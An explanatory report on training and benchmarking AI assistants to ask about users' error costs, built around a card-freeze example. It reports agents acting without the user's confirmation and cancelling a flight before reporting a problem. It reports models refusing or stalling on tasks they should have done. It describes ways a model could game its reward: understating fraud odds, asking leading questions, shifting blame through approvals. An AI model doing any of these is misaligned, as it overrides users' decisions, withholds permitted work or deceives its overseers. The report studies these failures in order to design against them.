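The October 2026 paper *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to ask what a user wants in a picture. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details from a long description of a photograph. The model could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail, and its reward was the share of those details that appeared in its final description. Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. It made almost no difference when the model could not ask questions, so the gain came from asking better ones.

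The trained models stopped asking questions too soon when they could choose how many to ask. Depending on the version and the simulated user, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. This isn't surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so no reward depended on the decision to stop. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience was no better than ordinary training, even when the models faced impatient users.

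The questions did work for real people. In a study with 76 participants, who could stop answering whenever they liked, people using the trained model answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the original. Their final pictures were also closer to the target, and each round took about a minute and a half less. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more text in total, so the number of questions alone overstates how much effort the training saved them.

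A penalty for each question can teach a model when to stop asking, as long as the penalty reflects the user's effort in answering. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) subtracts 0.1 for a question that takes moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for one that takes a lot, and adds 0.05 for a good interaction. Without these adjustments, the agent asked too many questions, and a lower share of them were good. Training could also base the penalty on the measure of effort that Zhang and colleagues use for testing.

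### Acting without a yes

Training with simulated users can also make a model stop asking a question it used to ask. In customer service tasks for a shop, Bao and colleagues blanked out the customer's "yes" before it reached the agent. The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead without it 18% of the time. After training with simulated customers who stated everything clearly, the agent went ahead 78% of the time.

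Bao and colleagues trace this to the reward, which depended only on whether the shop's database was correct at the end. The customers had in fact said yes, so going ahead produced the right database and asking again could not raise the score. An agent trained this way has no reason to wait for confirmation, so it may also go ahead when the customer would have said no.

A reward based only on results can teach an agent to guess a user's costs correctly, but it doesn't teach the agent to respect the user's right to decide. Permission therefore needs a separate rule. For example, a training program could mark as a failure any conversation in which the agent freezes a card without authority, even if the freeze turns out well.

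### A reward for questions about costs

These methods suggest a way to train a model to ask about error costs. The reward below is a synthesis of them that none of the studies proposes or tests. It would work as follows:

1. The program picks a case, such as a suspicious payment, with a probability taken from records of similar cases.
2. It draws a pair of error costs from data on how people differ and reveals them only to the simulated user.
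3. The model asks as many questions as it likes, then acts.
4. The program calculates a penalty and trains the model to make it small.

penalty = (expected loss of the action taken − expected loss of the best action) + charge × number of questions

The program calculates both losses with the user's hidden costs. The difference between them is the regret, which is zero if the model chose the action that suits this user. As in CLEAT, the program compares conversations that start from the same point, some with a question first and others without one.

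In the card example, a missed fraud costs 20 units, and a needless freeze costs 1 unit if the cardholder is at home and 10 if they are traveling. Suppose again that 70% of the simulated cardholders are at home, and that each question costs half a unit.

| Chance of fraud | What the model does | Penalty, at home | Penalty, traveling | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Leaves the card open without asking | 2.15 | 0 | 1.51 |
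| 15% | Freezes the card without asking | 0 | 5.50 | 1.65 |
| 15% | Asks, then does what suits the user | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15% | Asks, then leaves the card open regardless | 2.65 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 60% | Freezes the card without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Asks, then freezes the card | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model gets no reward for the act of asking. At a 15% chance of fraud, it scores highest when it asks and follows the answer, and lowest when it asks and ignores the answer. At 60%, it scores highest when it freezes the card without asking. This training needs no checklist of worthwhile questions, and it doesn't teach the model that a missing cost always rules out a decision.

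A single conversation can wrongly teach the model not to ask, though. Suppose the hidden user is a traveler with one card, and the chance of fraud is 15%. The model asks what would happen if it froze the card and the payment turned out to be genuine. The traveler says they couldn't pay for their hotel, so the model leaves the card open. It receives a penalty of 0.5 for asking, when leaving the card open without asking would have brought no penalty. The question is worth asking only because the user might have been at home, so the model has to be trained on the same payment many times with different users.

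The mix of simulated users therefore determines what the model learns. If fewer than about 23% or more than about 91% of them are at home, the model should learn not to ask at 15%. A developer who guesses this mix badly will train a model that asks the wrong people. Collecting the missing data on how people's costs vary may therefore be the hardest part of the scheme.

The program should also not divide the rewards by their spread. He and colleagues found that this step erased the size of the penalty in earlier training. When a group of attempts has only two kinds of result, dividing by the spread could make wasting half a unit on a question count as heavily as losing 5.5 units on a wrong freeze. Both CLEAT and the picture study leave this step out.

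The probability in the formula must also come from a source the model can't influence. If the program used the model's own estimate, the model could lower its penalty by reporting a 15% chance as 2%, which would make leaving the card open look right for everyone. Even without such an incentive, the models in Yamin and colleagues' study shifted their estimates when costs appeared.

### How the reward could go wrong

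The model might learn to ask leading questions. "You wouldn't want a thief to get your money, would you?" will get a yes from nearly everyone. If the program scored the model against the costs that users *state*, leading questions would score very well, because one short question would produce a clear answer and an apparently perfect decision. Scoring against hidden costs that the program fixed beforehand removes that advantage, but only if the simulated user can be misled. If a simulated traveler always answers accurately, a leading question scores as well as a neutral one. If the traveler goes along with the suggestion half the time, the average penalty with that user rises from 0.5 to 3.25, and the model has an incentive to ask neutrally.

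Another danger is that the model asks in order to shift the blame to the user. If a developer doesn't count losses against the model when the user approved the action, the model could avoid every penalty by asking for approval before anything risky, without explaining the risk. AskBench's scoring already favors asking, since it penalizes answering too early more than answering wrongly. To prevent this, the program should count the full loss against the model whoever approved the action. A request for permission may still be necessary, but it should earn no credit as a question about costs unless the answer could change what the model does.

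Simulated users may also be too cooperative. They usually reply at once, stay consistent and know their own costs, so a model trained with them could learn to ask for a cost ratio to the nearest whole number. Real cardholders may ignore the question or answer a different one. In the picture study, simulated users lost patience at random, but human participants answered fewer questions with the better assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough.

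One remedy is to train with more realistic simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to show 13 kinds of behavior seen in real conversations, including hiding some criteria, changing the requirements partway through and refusing to cooperate with clarifying questions. But Bao and colleagues found that standard training with users whose messages had sentences missing was not reliably better than training with clear users. The agents improved when the researchers also changed how the algorithm assigned credit, by comparing turns from different conversations in which the agent knew the same things and had the same things left to find out. For cost questions, that would mean comparing what the model does next in conversations where it has learned the same amount about the user's costs.

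## How can one test whether an assistant asks well and not too often?

A developer who has trained an assistant to ask about error costs still has to test whether it asks at the right moments and uses the answers. Counting its questions isn't enough, because the same question can be essential for one payment and pointless for another. No published test covers all of this behavior for a user's own error costs, but several cover parts of it.

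### Tests of whether to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but it omits the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, have no known answer or depend on opinion. Another language model scored the replies, counting both a request for the missing detail and "I don't know" as abstention.

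The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. An assistant that replied to every message with a question would score 100%. The researchers also checked how often models abstained when they should have answered, but this was rare among the 20 models tested, which were from 2024 and early 2025. That check would matter much more for a model trained to ask questions.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The two reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

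*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for each mistake. Half of its 15,000 questions come from AbstentionBench, and the other half are answerable questions from 17 other datasets, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. To set the penalties, the researchers used best-worst scaling, in which language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model combined these choices into a single scale, with the median penalty set at 2 points and the others ranging from 0.07 to 105. When 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71.

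A model earns 1 point for answering correctly or for declining a question that has no proper answer. It loses 2 points for declining an answerable question, and for a wrong answer it loses the penalty set for that answer. The overall score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. It also depends on which responses a model would withhold first if it had to withhold some, although in the main comparison this order depended only on whether the model had answered or declined. The table shows five of the 20 models.

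| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than any other model, but ranked 14th overall because it also answered many questions it should have declined. Reasoning still had the effect that Kirichenko and colleagues had found. When Lei and colleagues switched it on in four models, correct answers rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but appropriate refusals fell by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC rose for one model, barely changed for two and fell for the fourth. Telling the models to consider the possible harm of a mistake helped two of the four substantially and the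 other two hardly at all.

The penalties for wrong answers in UtilityBench don't come from the user. Each question has the same penalty for everybody, so the test can't reward an assistant for treating a traveler differently from someone at home. The testers also chose the penalty for needless refusals, which affects both when a model should answer and how models rank. If a question is answerable and a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). That threshold is about 97% when L is 105, but it is zero at the median L of 2, so even a wild guess is no worse than a refusal. The ranking of models changed little for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4 points, but it changed substantially from 16 points upward.

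UtilityBench also scores a clarifying request as a refusal. Asking for more detail loses 2 points if the question is answerable and earns the point if it is incomplete. Nobody replies to the request, and it earns the point even when it is too vague to obtain the missing detail. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize vague requests on incomplete questions, though they are a common failure. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports that models relying on prompts alone either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information.

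### Pairs that differ in one detail

A test can catch both too much and too little caution by pairing each task where the assistant should act with a nearly identical one where it should refuse or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs for agents that use software tools. The two versions differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. An agent gets credit only for handling both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

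Liu and colleagues checked what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Some agents canceled a flight, found there was no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. In the card example, an assistant makes the same mistake if it freezes the card and then asks whether the cardholder is traveling, though the transcript might look fine.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for a test of cost questions. It uses pairs of tasks in which a preference is missing from both but matters in only one. In one example, four people rank four apartments, and the rule is to choose the apartment whose lowest ranking by anyone is highest. In the first task, the model doesn't know whether one person prefers the third apartment to the first. The first apartment wins either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the second task, the model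 doesn't know whether the same person prefers the first apartment to the second. The winner depends on the answer, so the model should ask.

Other pairs leave out the rule for combining people's preferences, or set requirements that may be impossible to meet. When they are impossible, the model should propose the smallest change that makes the request feasible. A program computes the correct decision in every case, so no language model has to judge the answers. The main test has 4,320 tasks, and the model should simply act in half of them.

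| Model | Decisions correct | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. It failed to act in about 14% of those tasks but missed fewer than 1% of the cases that required a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar imbalance. Both models would have looked nearly perfect on a test containing only incomplete requests that needed a question.

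The wording of the instructions also affected the decisions. When Li and colleagues specified the required form of the answer more clearly on half of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct pairs rose from 85.7% to 89.2%. It reached 95.2% when the model also had to show its evidence, for instance by giving the best action under each possible preference. An assistant could similarly write down what it would do for a low and a high ratio of error costs before deciding whether to ask.

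Scoring programs can introduce errors. In a follow-up on whether models could finish a task after asking, the program rejected 501 of Gemini's 540 first replies because the model had wrapped them in code formatting. A tester who didn't read the replies might have concluded that Gemini can't ask questions.

These tasks contain no probabilities or error costs. Under their rule, a model should ask whenever two possible preferences lead to different choices, even if one is very unlikely and the difference matters little. In the card example, that rule would require a question at a 5% chance of fraud, where the answer saves only about 0.04 units.

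### A proposed test for questions about costs

The proposed test below adapts these designs to error costs, but it has not been run in any of the studies. It uses the card example with the same costs as before and needs four kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Costs stated | 15% chance of fraud. The cardholder has said that a needless freeze would be half as bad as a missed fraud. | Leave the card open without asking |
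| Costs missing and decisive | 15% chance of fraud. Nothing indicates whether the cardholder is traveling. | Ask, then follow the answer |
| Costs missing but irrelevant | 60% chance of fraud. Nothing indicates whether the cardholder is traveling. | Freeze the card without asking |
| Costs clear from context | 15% chance of fraud. The cardholder checked in to a hotel abroad this morning and has no other card. | Leave the card open without asking |

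The tester supplies the probability, so that a poor forecast doesn't look like a poor decision about asking. If the assistant had to estimate the chance of fraud itself and put it at 2%, acting without asking would be reasonable given that estimate. A second version could require the assistant to make its own estimate and record it in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did.

Whether a missing cost matters depends on the range of plausible cost ratios, which here runs from 2 (traveling) to 20 (at home). If the tester also allowed for someone with a ratio of 0.5, whose threshold is 67%, the user's answer could change the action in the case at 60%. The tester should therefore choose cases well away from the thresholds at either end of the range. The tester shouldn't count a question as missed or needless when the answer would change the action but isn't worth the user's effort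 to give, such as in cases between about 5% and 8%.

Cases should also come in pairs that an assistant can't tell apart by superficial clues. The hotel booking might be for the cardholder in one version and for their daughter in the other, where the missing cost again determines what the assistant should do. The tester should vary how users state their costs, so that a model can't pass by spotting one recurring phrase.

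Five measures cover what can go wrong:

- **Regret** is the expected loss beyond that of an assistant that knows the user's costs, as in the training reward. It uses the probability of fraud instead of the actual outcome, so bad luck doesn't count as a mistake.
- **Questions per conversation** measures the burden on the user, ideally along with the time each question takes.
- **Needless questions** is the share of conversations in which the assistant asked although the right action was already clear.
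- **Missed questions** is the share of decisive cases in which the assistant acted without asking.
- **Response to the answer** requires two runs of the same decisive case, one with a user at home and one with a traveler. The assistant passes if it asks both and then freezes only the first card.

### Two imaginary assistants

Suppose the test has 400 conversations, 100 of each kind, and 70% of the users in each group are at home. One assistant asks a question in every conversation and follows the answer. A second never asks. It uses any costs it can find in the conversation and otherwise does what is best on average, leaving the card open at 15% and freezing it at 60%. A third, shown in the last column, asks only in the decisive cases.

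| Measure | Always asks | Never asks | Asks only when decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Questions per conversation | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Needless questions | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Missed questions | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Response to the answer | Correct | No answers to follow | Correct |
| Average regret plus half a unit per question | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

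Measuring only regret would give a perfect score to the assistant that always asks, and counting only questions would give one to the assistant that never asks. The regret of the assistant that never asks comes entirely from the decisive cases, where it leaves the card open for 70 people at home, at an extra expected cost of 2.15 units each.

A single score that combines regret and questions depends on the mix of cases. The assistant that never asks scores better here only because a quarter of the cases are decisive. If more than about a third were, the other assistant would score better, so a developer could favor either one by changing the mix. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each kind of case and base any combined score on the mix that the assistant will meet in practice.

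An assistant could also ask only in the decisive cases but leave the card open whatever the user replied. It would ask no needless questions and miss no necessary ones, yet its regret would be 0.38, the same as if it never asked, and users would have answered 100 questions for nothing. Only the measure of how it responds to answers would show that it ignores them.

### Simulated users with hidden costs

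Developers will want to run such a test thousands of times, so they will need simulated users. As in training, each simulated user has hidden costs of error, which the scoring program also uses. For example, developers might privately tell a simulated user that it is in Lisbon with only one card, that needlessly freezing the card would be half as bad as missing a fraud, and that it should mention these facts only if asked.

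A simulated user may reveal information before the assistant asks for it. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 customer service tasks while the agent, GPT-5.5, stayed the same. The simulated customers were told to wait until the agent asked for information, but their most common failure was to volunteer it, as when one opened by giving a name and phone number. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points, so a tester looking only at success would hardly notice it. But in successful conversations with customers who volunteered information, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

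That leak is serious for a test of asking. If a simulated traveler opens with "I'm in Lisbon and this is my only card", the costs are already clear, so the case is no longer decisive and an assistant that never asks will do well. The tester should check each transcript for leaks and relabel or discard the affected cases. The tester should also use more than one simulator, because changing only the model that played the customer raised GPT-5.5's average success from 64% to 80%.

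Simulated users behave differently from people even when they follow their instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators were too cooperative and polite, and gave more details at once. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Rewriting one simulator's prompt to correct these differences made some of its behavior more human but made it less like people overall.

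The gap between simulated and real users is probably wider for error costs than for order numbers, because a simulated traveler only has to repeat the cost ratio in its brief, while a real traveler may never have thought about it. To imitate real users, a tester could give some simulated users only a situation, with no numbers, and have others answer "a lot worse", contradict themselves or say nothing. To pass, an assistant must do well with these users too, not only with those who give precise answers.

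Training can make simulated users sound more natural. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model on messages from real users. They then rewarded it for conveying its assigned request and for writing messages that a detector of simulated users classified as real, and they kept retraining the detector as the simulator improved. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, met their standards for both in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

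They found that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two ordinary chatbots playing users revealed 70% to 77%. This matters for testing questions about costs, because an assistant tested with such chatbots has less left to ask about. UserLM-2.0 came closer to the human pattern, but it learned only from chatbot conversations, which don't include users watching an agent act on an account.

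It is also hard to tell whether a simulator is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goals, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether existing methods for rating simulators scored the spoiled versions lower. Methods from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores even favored the users who approved broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had chosen the faults themselves. None of the six simulators they compared was best on every measure, which included ranking agents correctly, behaving like real users as a group and staying true to an individual user's goals.

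The same method would work for a test of cost questions. The tester could swap the hidden costs of a traveler and someone at home without changing the costs used for scoring, or make every simulated user agree with whatever the assistant suggests. If the assistant's scores hardly change, the test isn't measuring whether the assistant learns from the answers.

### Trials with people

Real users have to fill in the satisfaction survey, because simulated users can't show whether people find the questions worth answering. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants about the number of questions, the effort of answering them and whether they would use the agent again. On that last point, GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations were much more positive than the participants' ratings.

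A trial could randomly assign people to an assistant that asks about costs when they are decisive, one that states a default, or one that acts without doing either. Regret is hard to measure in such a trial because nobody knows the participants' true costs. In a laboratory, researchers can set the costs by paying participants less after each kind of error, as in the experiment with the gremlins. They can then calculate regret exactly, but they don't learn whether the assistant can discover what people care about in their own lives. A trial with real decisions can test that better, but researchers have to measure participants' costs separately, which is difficult.

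The time spent should include reading the question, answering it and correcting any misunderstanding. The analysis should include everyone who started, with whatever action applied after they left, because excluding people who quit can make a burdensome assistant look good. Suppose 20% of cardholders close the app when the question appears, and their cards stay open. At a 15% chance of fraud, regret is zero among the people who answer. Across everyone, it is 0.2 × 0.7 × 2.15, or about 0.3 units, because 70% of those who left were at home and needed a freeze.

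Researchers should measure satisfaction with the decision both immediately and some weeks later, since trials of decision aids suggest that regret can take time to develop. One person's satisfaction is a poor guide, because it depends partly on luck. If the assistant freezes cards at a 15% chance of fraud, 85% of those freezes will be needless, even for people whose costs of error justified them. Comparing the average satisfaction of randomly assigned groups removes much of this problem, because luck should affect the groups about equally.

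Averages can also hide a burden on particular users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though one group had only 22 members. Simulated users also predicted the agent's success less accurately for the AAVE speakers, so a developer relying on simulation would have had less reliable information about the group for whom the agent failed more often.

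GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may have a smaller gap. But asking about costs of error could create another gap, because users must put an unfamiliar comparison into words and the assistant must understand their reply. A trial should report time, abandonment, repeated questions and satisfaction separately by age, dialect, first language and disability, and recruit enough people in each group to compare them reliably. An overall average of 1.2 questions per conversation wouldn't show that older users needed three attempts to explain what a frozen card would mean for them and then gave up.
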